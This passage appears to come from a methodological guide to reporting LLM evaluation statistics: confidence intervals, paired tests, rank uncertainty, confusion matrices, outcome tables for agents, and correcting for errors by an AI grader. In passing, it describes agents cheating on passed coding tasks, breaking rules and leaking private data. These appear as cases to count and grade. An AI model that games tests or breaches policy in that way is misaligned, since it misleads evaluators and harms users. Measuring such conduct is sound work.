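The test and the interval disagree because the exact test, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, is stricter than that in practice. The counts are whole numbers, so with 36 disagreements, p jumps from 0.065 for a split of 24 to 12 to 0.029 for a split of 25 to 11. The test therefore gives a false positive in only 2.9% of cases where no difference exists. The mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed split, has a false-positive rate closer to 5% on average,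 but the rate can exceed 5%.

Arawjo recommends the mid-p test for pass-or-fail comparisons with 15 to 100 items, along with an interval by Bonett and Price that adds one to each count of disagreements before calculating. These are the results of all the methods on the 200 questions, a somewhat larger test than Arawjo had in mind:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Unpaired interval | −3.0 to 15.0 points |
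| Paired interval | 0.2 to 11.8 points |
| Bonett-Price interval | 0.02 to 11.9 points |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.065 |
| McNemar mid-p test | p = 0.047 |

The four paired methods show roughly the same strength of evidence, but their results fall on different sides of the 5% threshold. The analysis plan should therefore name the test. The report should give the interval and the counts first and avoid resting the conclusion on the word "significant". A fair statement would be: "The first model scored 6.0 points higher on the same 200 questions (95% paired interval 0.2 to 11.8; exact McNemar p = 0.065). It alone was right on 24 questions, and the second model alone was right on 12. The evidence for a lead is weak, and the lead could be close to zero."

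The test was also too small for a difference of this size. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference of δ in 80% of tests at the 5% significance level. If each model answers each question once, it simplifies to:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the item-by-item differences) / δ²

That variance is 0.176 in the example, so detecting a difference of 6 points would take about 385 questions. With 200 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. The evaluator can calculate this before paying for any runs, using results from an earlier pair of models to estimate the variance.

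### Small test sets

Many current evaluations are small because twenty carefully built agent tasks may cost more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well the usual intervals work on small evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 test results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often the intervals contained it.

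With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The 92.5% is an average over all levels of accuracy, and the interval is least reliable near 0% and 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 100 questions right about 13% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. This will happen often on a benchmark that most new models nearly saturate.

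For an agent that passes 20 of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. If it passes 19, the simple interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, then updates this with the results. After 20 passes and 30 failures, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(21, 31) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Given the starting assumption, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy. Many readers mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval the same way. The older Clopper-Pearson interval, which software often labels "exact", contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

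The Bayesian approach also works for scores that aren't simple averages, such as F1. The software adds one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix, generates thousands of plausible matrices from them, calculates F1 for each and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. Filter A's F1 is 50%, with an interval of roughly 36% to 62%.

Bootstrapping is a common alternative, in which software repeatedly draws new samples from the observed items and measures how much the score varies. It did badly on small tests in these simulations, and Arawjo found the same in a much wider set, which covered pass rates from 2% to 98%, partial credit and five-point ratings. He also drew small samples from real benchmarks and checked whether the intervals contained the full-benchmark score. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. For paired pass-or-fail results, none reached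 95% coverage even with 100 items. Bootstrapping is a popular default and needs no formula, so a language model writing the analysis may well use it unless the plan names another method.

The two studies disagree about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' answers. Arawjo found that the Bonett-Price interval had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster, and that the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items. Bowyer and colleagues tested their method mostly on data simulated from its own assumptions, which favours it, though it generally still did at least as well as the simple interval when they changed those assumptions. Arawjo's tests included very lopsided disagreements, such as one model winning almost every question on which the two differ. For a routine pass-or-fail comparison, Bonett-Price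 is easier to defend.

For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every test size, though the simulated data matched that model's assumptions. An evaluator with 30 questions on six passages should treat the width of a clustered interval as a minimum.

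Arawjo's software, evalstats, selects a method based on the type of data and the number of items, and does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgement call. Below it, a report can just list the results, because readers can understand "7 of 9 tasks" without an interval. Adding the Wilson interval of 45% to 94% would, however, discourage them from converting the result to 78% and comparing it with another model's 70%.

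### Repeated runs

Suppose the evaluator runs every item several times. The variance of the average score then has two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between items and the other from the model's varying answers to the same item. With n items and K answers to each, Miller writes it as:

Variance = (variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n

Increasing K, the number of answers per question, reduces only the variance from randomness in the model's answers, while increasing n, the number of questions, also reduces the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

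Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation within items, though this may seem to take less computation than repeats. On true-or-false questions in the same example, the model would then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. The variation moves from within the items to between them, where repeats can't reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score, so the report would describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

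To calculate the interval for the wider population of tasks, the analyst first averages the answers to each item and then applies the usual formula to the item averages, with n as the number of items. Milletarì and Kundu compare this with the mistake of counting every answer as a separate item, using simulated results for 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with an average pass rate of 48.25%:

| What the analyst calculates | Standard error | 95% margin |
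|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs only (these 20 tasks) | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| All 400 results as separate tasks | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Variation between tasks and runs (similar tasks) | 7.3 points | 14.4 points |

The first row gives the right uncertainty for these 20 tasks alone, and the third gives it for generalizing to similar tasks. The 2.5-point figure in the middle row is right for neither purpose. It would also keep shrinking with more runs, even though the evaluator had learned nothing about tasks outside the 20.

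Scores can vary little between runs even when sampling error is large. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on detecting money laundering in two simulated sets of bank transactions. Each combination of model, dataset and prompt was run five times, with two prompts in total. The standard deviation of F1 between runs was below 0.5 points in 26 of the 28 combinations, so the results would seem very precise if a report gave only "± 0.5".

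But every run used the same few thousand transactions, selected from more than a million. The researchers kept all the illicit transactions and a small share of the legitimate ones. When they estimate F1 for the full set, most of those legitimate transactions each represent hundreds of others. In a separate test of this sampling method with two conventional classifiers, the average 95% interval for the full-set F1 was between 27 and 55 points wide, depending on the dataset and classifier. Those intervals tend to be too wide and describe different classifiers, so their widths can't be compared directly with the spread between runs. Nitarach and colleagues report run spread and sampling uncertainty separately, and an AI-written report should do the same.

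Agent reports often also use repeated runs to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 runs on a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is the share of possible sets of five runs in which every run succeeded, which is 252 / 15,504, or 1.6%. Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. This method overestimates pass^5 on average, because chance variation in the pass rate raises the fifth power more than it lowers it. The analyst should calculate the unbiased estimate for each task, average the results and base the interval on the variation between tasks.

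The choice of score can change the conclusion. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. The trained model was clearly better on a single attempt, but for the chance of at least one success in 5 or 20 attempts, the interval for the difference included zero. They suggest that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

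### Ranks

Leaderboards turn scores into ranks, which hides the uncertainty. The model in third place may be 0.1 or 10 points ahead of the one in fourth.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to calculate a confidence interval for a model's rank. The analyst compares the model with each of the others, using paired tests corrected for the number of comparisons. The best rank in the interval is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than the model and 9 are significantly worse, the interval is 3 to 6.

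The correction is necessary because 15 models make 105 pairs. If all the models were equally good, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would still produce about five significant differences.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model had answered 100 questions per subject under 100 different wordings of the prompt. They tried three definitions of an independent unit:

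| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 570,000 | Every model has a single rank |
| Each subject | 57 | Ranks overlap, and three models could each be fourth |
| Each prompt wording | 100 | Nearly the same as with each answer |

All three analyses used the same scores and differed only in how they defined a unit. Treating 570,000 answers as independent makes the ranking look certain, but it supports conclusions only about those questions and prompts. Predicting which model would do best in a new subject requires the second analysis. Using only 57 of the prompts made little difference, so the wider intervals for subjects come from real variation between subjects rather than the smaller number of units. A model that was clearly best in one subject could be indistinguishable from the others in another, and in virology nearly all the models were indistinguishable.

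These intervals have a 95% confidence level for each model separately, so a report that claims an entire leaderboard is correct needs wider intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest setting a minimum difference that matters, such as 2 points, and testing whether one model beats another by more than that. With enough data, a lead of 0.2 points can be statistically significant but too small to justify switching models.

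### Mistakes to look for in the text

An interval can mislead readers if the report doesn't state how it was calculated. On its own, "95% CI: 43% to 53%" could describe 400 separate tasks or 20 tasks that the agent attempted 20 times each. The text should name the method, the unit and the number of units. For Filter A, it could read, "It blocked 20 of 50 harmful requests in one run (40%; 95% Wilson interval over requests, 28% to 54%)."

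The "±" sign is also commonly misread, because the number after it can be a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% margin. Suppose a judge model rates 400 answers from 0 to 10, with an average of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is 0.1 and the 95% margin is 0.2. A report that gives "7.2 ± 2.0" as the uncertainty of the average overstates the 95% margin by a factor of ten. A reader who takes "± 0.1" for the 95% margin understates it by half. For a pass-or-fail score, readers can check which figure is given by calculating the standard error. If a report gives "84.0% ± 1.2" for 1,000 independent items, the 1.2 matches the standard error, and the 95% margin is 2.3. A figure that matches neither may be the spread between runs.

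Writers also make the mistake of treating overlapping intervals as evidence that two models are equally good. In the 200-question example, the models' separate intervals, about 66% to 78% and about 59% to 73%, overlap a lot, yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict a test even when the models answer different questions, because two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, whereas 2.8 is enough for a significant difference. Calculating the interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

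A language model may write "significantly outperforms" when nobody has run a significance test. Every such phrase should be traceable to a named test in the run record, with a p-value or interval and the number of comparisons made. If it isn't, the writer should replace the phrase with the size of the difference.

Words such as "comparable", "on par" and "no meaningful difference" need the same scrutiny, especially when the test was small. In the money-laundering test by Nitarach and colleagues, the language models' precision was close to that of a system that flags every transaction, but they state that this doesn't establish equivalence. To claim that two models are equivalent, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The paired interval of 0.2 to 11.8 points would fail for any limit below 11.8.

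## Reporting the confusion matrix and the pattern of errors

The four counts of a classifier's confusion matrix show which kinds of mistakes produced a score, which a confidence interval doesn't. Readers can use these counts to calculate the standard measures, estimate how the system would do where harmful requests are rarer, and weigh false positives and false negatives by how much each matters to them.

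### Measures from the four counts

The two filters differ in recall and precision despite their equal accuracy, and the same counts give three more measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. F1 combines precision and recall, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true classes and the filter's verdicts. With TP, FP, FN and TN for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives:

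F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| F1 | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.69 |

F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which class the analyst calls positive. If "harmless" were the positive class, both filters would have an F1 of 97.9%, but their MCCs would not change. However, the MCC formula divides by zero for a filter that blocks nothing, so the software returns no value. A report that leaves out rows without a value would omit the least useful filter in the comparison.

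### When harmful requests are rare

In the test set, 5% of the requests are harmful. Suppose that only 0.5% are harmful in the company's real traffic, and that each filter keeps its recall and false positive rate. These are the results to expect from 100,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 200 | 450 |
| Harmful requests let through | 300 | 50 |
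| Harmless requests blocked | 1,047 | 3,666 |
| Precision | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| F1 | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| MCC | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Two in three of Filter A's blocks were correct in the test, but only about one in six would be correct in use. Filter A now has the higher F1, although neither filter has changed. Accuracy would be 98.7% for A, 96.3% for B and 99.5% for a filter that blocked nothing.

Nitarach and colleagues give a more extreme example from their money-laundering test. Their reduced test set has one illicit transaction for every two legitimate ones, so a system that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% and an F1 of 50.0%. On the full version of one dataset, the same system's precision would be 0.123% and its F1 0.246%. A report should therefore state the share of positives in the test set next to any precision or F1 figure.

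The recalculation assumes that harmful requests in real traffic are as easy to recognise as those in the test, which may be wrong if the test's makers picked obvious or unusually tricky ones. Small counts also add uncertainty, since Filter A's false positive rate is based on 10 errors. The rate's 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.9% would by itself put A's precision in use between about 9% and 26%.

### What each error costs

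A reader can choose between the filters by deciding how many wrong blocks are as bad as one missed harmful request. Call this number c. On 100,000 requests, Filter A then costs the equivalent of 300c + 1,047 wrong blocks and Filter B costs 50c + 3,666. Having no filter costs 500c. Comparing the three gives:

| One missed harmful request is as bad as | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5.2 wrong blocks | No filter |
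| 5.2 to 10.5 wrong blocks | Filter A |
| More than 10.5 wrong blocks | Filter B |

In the test set, B was the better choice at any c above 1. The threshold is about ten times higher in real traffic because there are about ten times as many harmless requests for each harmful one. Such thresholds are more useful than calling one filter "stricter", and a report's author can calculate them without knowing how bad each kind of error is for the reader.

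### Lost evidence in literature screening

The best evidence on how often researchers publish the matrix comes from systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Researchers first screen thousands of titles and abstracts, some now with the help of language models. A relevant paper that the model rejects may never reach the review, while an irrelevant one that it keeps wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

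*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers that evaluated language models for literature screening. Only seven published full confusion matrices, and another four gave enough totals to rebuild them. Seventeen reported accuracy and three reported MCC. Five claimed that the models saved work, but none of the five accounted for the consequences of missed papers. The 29 papers were a convenience sample and one researcher extracted the data, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field.

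In one of the 29 papers, Delgado-Chaves and colleagues tested 18 models on three biomedical reviews. According to the abstract, the models correctly classified an average of 4,294 of about 4,500 titles and abstracts in the first review. Only 172 of the 4,500 were relevant. Gemma:7b was 96.2% accurate but found none of the relevant ones, while Llama3.1:8b was 91.8% accurate and found 82. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers.

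Madeyski and colleagues call this share of missed papers "lost evidence" and say the problem is clear only because the study published all its matrices. That slightly overstates the case, since the study also reported recall, and lost evidence is 100% minus recall. Most of the 29 papers reported recall in some form, but without the matrix, readers can't weigh the missed papers against the extra reading.

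Madeyski and colleagues also reanalysed a benchmark of nine models and 24 reviews in software engineering. In one review of 9,695 papers, 515 were relevant. Three of the models did as follows:

| Model | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the nine models and GPT-4.1 mini the highest MCC. The same calculation as for the filters, applied to these two and GPT-4o, makes Claude the best choice if missing a relevant paper is less than 1.2 times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one. GPT-4.1 mini is best from 1.2 to 7.2, and GPT-4o above that. Few reviewers would put the ratio below 7, so those who chose by accuracy or MCC would probably pick the wrong model.

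Madeyski and colleagues propose a weighted MCC that multiplies the counts for relevant papers by a chosen number, 10 by default. This weighted MCC ranks GPT-4o first here. But they acknowledge having no independent reason for choosing 10, and a value of 0.72 is hard to interpret. A table of counts with the cost thresholds seems easier for most readers to use.

The matrices also revealed a fault in the benchmark. Two of its 24 reviews contained no irrelevant papers, so any model that kept at least one paper had a precision of 100% on them. This raised the models' average precision.

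### More than two classes

With 12 classes, a confusion matrix has 144 cells, which is too many for the body of a report. The full table should go in an appendix or a data file, with a shorter one in the text. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 customer messages into 12 categories:

| True category | Messages | Correct | Most common wrong category | Other wrong categories | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
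| Billing | 400 | 368 | 20 (refunds) | 9 | 3 |
| Refunds | 250 | 215 | 28 (billing) | 5 | 2 |
| Fraud reports | 40 | 29 | 8 (billing) | 2 | 1 |
| Nine others | 310 | 279 | – | 25 | 6 |

Each row adds up to the number of messages in its category, so no errors are missing. The table keeps the largest categories and any category where mistakes are serious. The model sent eight fraud reports to the billing department, where they might wait for days. These eight reports make up less than 1% of the messages, so a list of the most frequent errors could easily omit them.

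Merging categories is a riskier way to save space. If the writer combined billing and refunds, 48 errors would be counted as correct and accuracy would rise from 89.1% to 93.9%.

A model's wrong labels can also be systematic. In one of Nitarach and colleagues' datasets, models had to name the laundering pattern behind each suspicious transaction. When GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged legitimate transactions, it tended to assign them one pattern if the prompt included worked examples and another if it didn't. A reader who saw only the number of false positives wouldn't know that the prompt had affected which pattern the model assigned.

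### Refusals and invalid outputs

A system that returns nothing has not given a verdict, so these cases need their own column. Suppose again that 20 of Filter A's 30 misses were timeouts:

| True class | Blocked | Let through | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 940 | 0 |

A's recall is 40% if the product lets unanswered requests through and 80% if it blocks them. The reader can work out both figures from the three columns, but could work out only the 40% if the report counted timeouts as ordinary misses. In literature screening, Madeyski and colleagues recommend counting unanswered papers as positives, because a person would then have to read them.

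In Nitarach and colleagues' study, the scoring program counted a missing answer as a verdict of "legitimate". Qwen3.5-27B gave no answer for 38.7% of the transactions in one setting, mostly because the prompts exceeded its configured length limit. An ordinary two-column matrix would make it look as if the model had judged those transactions legitimate. The study's separate error table lists them as "no response".

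### Outcome tables for agents

Most agent tasks have no true class, because the agent is supposed to solve all of them. A table of outcomes can replace the matrix. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, the agent passed 120, and 10 of its failures were on tasks with faulty tests. Suppose someone reads the transcripts and finds that the agent cheated on four of the coding tasks it passed:

| Tasks | Solved | Failed | Timed out | Cheated | Grader error |
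|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (140) | 92 | 22 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Research (60) | 24 | 18 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

Each task appears in only one column, so the report needs a rule for where to count a run in which the agent both cheats and times out. Readers who would score the cheating or the timeouts differently can recalculate the result. They can also see that the agent ran out of time on 27% of the research tasks but only 10% of the coding tasks, which suggests giving it more time for research.

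Grader errors can be common enough to matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

Some agent tasks include decisions with a right answer, and a confusion matrix works well for these. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models industrial quality-control projects. At certain points the data either justified the next analysis or ruled it out, for example because a measuring instrument was too imprecise. The models chose correctly in 92% of the matched decisions where they should have continued, and in 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course.

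There were 146 matched decisions of the first kind and 52 of the second, so overall accuracy was about 73%. An agent that always continued would have scored 74%.

Reporting each row of the confusion matrix separately also helps in judging fixes. When the prompt told the highest-scoring agent that it was allowed to stop, its accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on cases where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% on cases where it should have continued. Overall accuracy fell by about three points, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the improvement.

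Peng and colleagues counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. In a separate review of 11 agents, experts estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course.

### Subgroups and difficulty

The rest of the error structure needs a few small tables of its own, one for each question:

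| Question | Minimum table | When to leave a rate uninterpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Does one group or difficulty level do worse? | Items and errors of each kind, by group or level | Fewer than 30 items in its denominator |
| How bad are the errors? | Errors by severity and type | Fewer than 30 runs, but always list severe errors |
| Do the same items fail again? | Items solved in all runs, some runs and no runs | Fewer than 5 runs per item or 30 items |
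| Do two systems fail together? | Both right, only one right, both wrong | Fewer than 30 items that both got wrong |

The limit of 30 is a rule of thumb based on the width of the intervals. At a score of 70%, the 95% Wilson interval is 40% to 89% for 10 items, 52% to 83% for 30, and 60% to 78% for 100. Even with 30 items in each of two groups, the scores must differ by more than about 23 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With fewer than 30 items in a group, the report can still include the counts, but it shouldn't include a claim that the system is weaker in one group.

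The denominator for recall is the number of harmful requests in the group. If the 50 harmful requests in the 1,000-request test set were spread evenly over five languages, each language would have only 10. Filter A might block two of ten in Polish and six of ten in Spanish, and an exact test would give p = 0.17. The evaluator would need more harmful requests before making any claim about languages. A report that compares many groups should also state how many it compared, since one of them will often look bad by chance.

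An overall score can also hide how an agent's results vary with difficulty. Suppose a test has 150 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. One agent solves 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, while another solves 70% of each. Both score 70% overall, but the second is much better for someone whose tasks are mostly hard. The evaluator should set the difficulty levels before the test, for example by how long each task takes a person. If the levels came from the agent's own results, the agent would do badly on the "hard" tasks by definition.

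### Severity

Rabanser and colleagues separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how much harm it does. A language model rates the violations, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is:

Safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor violation in 16 of 200 runs scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. An agent that commits a severe violation in 4 of 200 runs gets the same score, 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98, even though a company might accept 16 clumsy replies but not four disclosures of private data.

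Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report violations by severity and type. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends that test reports include recurring failures and the frequency and severity of errors, and it does not combine its measures into one score.

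A severe failure belongs in the report even if it happened only once. The text can describe the failure and give the number of runs without estimating a rate.

### Failures that repeat

A score of 50% could come from an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks or from one that has an even chance on each. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by how many repeated runs succeed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For two of the agents, their figures give these shares of tasks over five attempts:

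| Agent | Average score | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve only 0.5% of them in all five attempts and fail 12% in all five. Its failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks. Retrying could help with the 37.4% that it solves sometimes, if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Five failures don't prove that the agent can't solve a task, because a task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

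Rabanser and colleagues summarise this with a consistency score, which is 1 if an agent always gets the same outcome on each task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score can't replace the three columns.

Different items may also fail for the same reason. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) used a separate language model to write small programs that each detect one recurring mistake, such as trying to change a constant in computer code. When five small open models summarised conversations, the three most useful programs for each model detected between 32% and 76% of the summaries that leaked private data. But for one model writing TypeScript, the top three detected none of the errors. A short list of common mistakes can therefore be very informative, but the report should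 give the share of errors that the list covers.

### Errors that models share

Companies sometimes run several models and take the majority answer, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These were older models, but a newer test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), is consistent with this. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

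The evaluator can report shared errors using the paired table from the 200-question example, where both models were wrong on 44 questions and exactly one was wrong on 36. Suppose they gave the same wrong answer to 26 of the 44. The rate of agreement when both are wrong is then 59%, with an interval of 44% to 72%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which would give 26 of 80, or 33%. Either measure is reasonable, but the report must state the denominator.

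Claims about shared errors need a large test because they depend on the questions that both models got wrong, which are few. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions, and one of its comparisons was based on just 12 questions that both models got wrong. The paper rightly calls the analysis exploratory.

If the items have true classes, the paired table should be split by class. Nitarach and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with a conventional classifier:

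| Who was right | Illicit transactions | Legitimate transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 652 | 311 |
| Only the classifier | 59 | 2,064 |
| Only the language model | 410 | 23 |
| Neither | 130 | 104 |

The language model caught 410 of the 540 illicit transactions that the classifier missed, largely because it flagged nearly everything. It also wrongly flagged 2,168 of the 2,502 legitimate transactions. The first figure alone would overstate how well the two models work together.

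### When a confusion matrix is the wrong tool

A confusion matrix needs a fixed set of classes and a true class for every item. A summary that a judge rated 7 out of 10 has no true class. The report's writer could count every score of 7 or higher as a pass, but that only produces a pass rate.

For quality scores, the report should show how many answers received each rating. With 400 answers, it might show that 210 scored 9 or 10, 130 scored 7 or 8, 40 scored 4 to 6, and 20 scored 3 or less. Someone should then read the 20 worst and list what went wrong, since an invented fact and an awkward sentence can receive the same low rating.

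For tasks that extract information from documents, Madeyski and colleagues suggest counting the correct, missing and spurious entries for each field in a table. Suppose a model looks for the end date in 200 contracts, of which 160 have one. It finds the right date in 140, gives a wrong date in 8 and misses the date in 12. Of the 40 contracts without an end date, it correctly leaves the field blank for 33 and invents a date for 7. The accuracy is 86.5%, but the seven invented dates may be the most dangerous errors, because a reviewer would check the contract if the field were blank but not if it held a plausible date.

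## Correcting for the mistakes of an AI grader

The calculations so far assume the grader's verdicts are correct. A language-model grader gets some of them wrong, so the share of transcripts it flags for misbehaviour differs from the share that contain misbehaviour. Grading more transcripts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. To correct the score, the evaluator needs a second confusion matrix, which compares the grader's verdicts with human labels.

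Suppose a grader reads 1,000 transcripts of an agent's work and flags 30 of them (3.0%) as misbehaviour. The evaluator also runs it on 250 other transcripts that people have labelled:

| Human label | Grader flags | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour (50) | 40 | 10 |
| No misbehaviour (200) | 4 | 196 |

The grader's recall is 80% (40 of 50) and its specificity is 98% (196 of 200).

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

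The grader flags some transcripts correctly and others by mistake:

Observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model graders. In the example, the correction gives (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.3%. About 13 of the 1,000 transcripts would contain misbehaviour. The grader would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 20 others, so two in three flags would be false alarms.

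If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be zero, because a grader that wrongly flags 3% of sound transcripts would produce 30 flags even if the agent never misbehaved. Below 97%, the formula gives a negative rate, which analysts usually report as zero.

The bias can also go the other way. This grader overstates any true rate below 9.1% and understates any rate above it. If 40% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, it would flag only 33.2% of all transcripts.

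### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, namely the observed rate, the recall and the specificity. The delta method approximates how the sampling errors in all three carry through to the result. Here p is the observed rate from n transcripts, θ is the corrected rate, r is the recall from m₁ human-labelled positives, and s is the specificity from m₀ human-labelled negatives:

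Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

With 50 positives and 200 negatives, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about the specificity contributes 76% of the variance, the 1,000 graded transcripts contribute 23%, and the recall contributes less than 1%. Grading a million transcripts instead of 1,000 would only reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. Having people label 1,000 negatives instead of 200 would reduce it to 0.9.

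The usual interval for the uncorrected score of 3.0% runs from 1.9% to 4.1%. It excludes the corrected estimate of 1.3% and appears to rule out zero. Lee and colleagues' interval, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 0% to 4.0%. In their simulations of a grader with 90% recall and 70% specificity, intervals like this contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at the few true scores where the grader's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

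With so few labels, it may be better to ignore the grader's verdicts. If people labelled 250 randomly chosen transcripts and the evaluator used only those labels, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, half as large as with the correction. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that is easier for graders.

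When flags are this rare, a good plan is to have people read all 30 flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they confirm 10 of the 30 and find no misbehaviour in a random sample of 220 from the 970 that the grader passed. At least 10 of the 1,000 transcripts then contain misbehaviour and, with 95% confidence, no more than 21 do. This takes the same 250 labels and gives a range of 1.0% to 2.1%, much narrower than 0% to 4.0%, but the narrower range applies only to these 1,000 transcripts.

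### Prediction-powered inference

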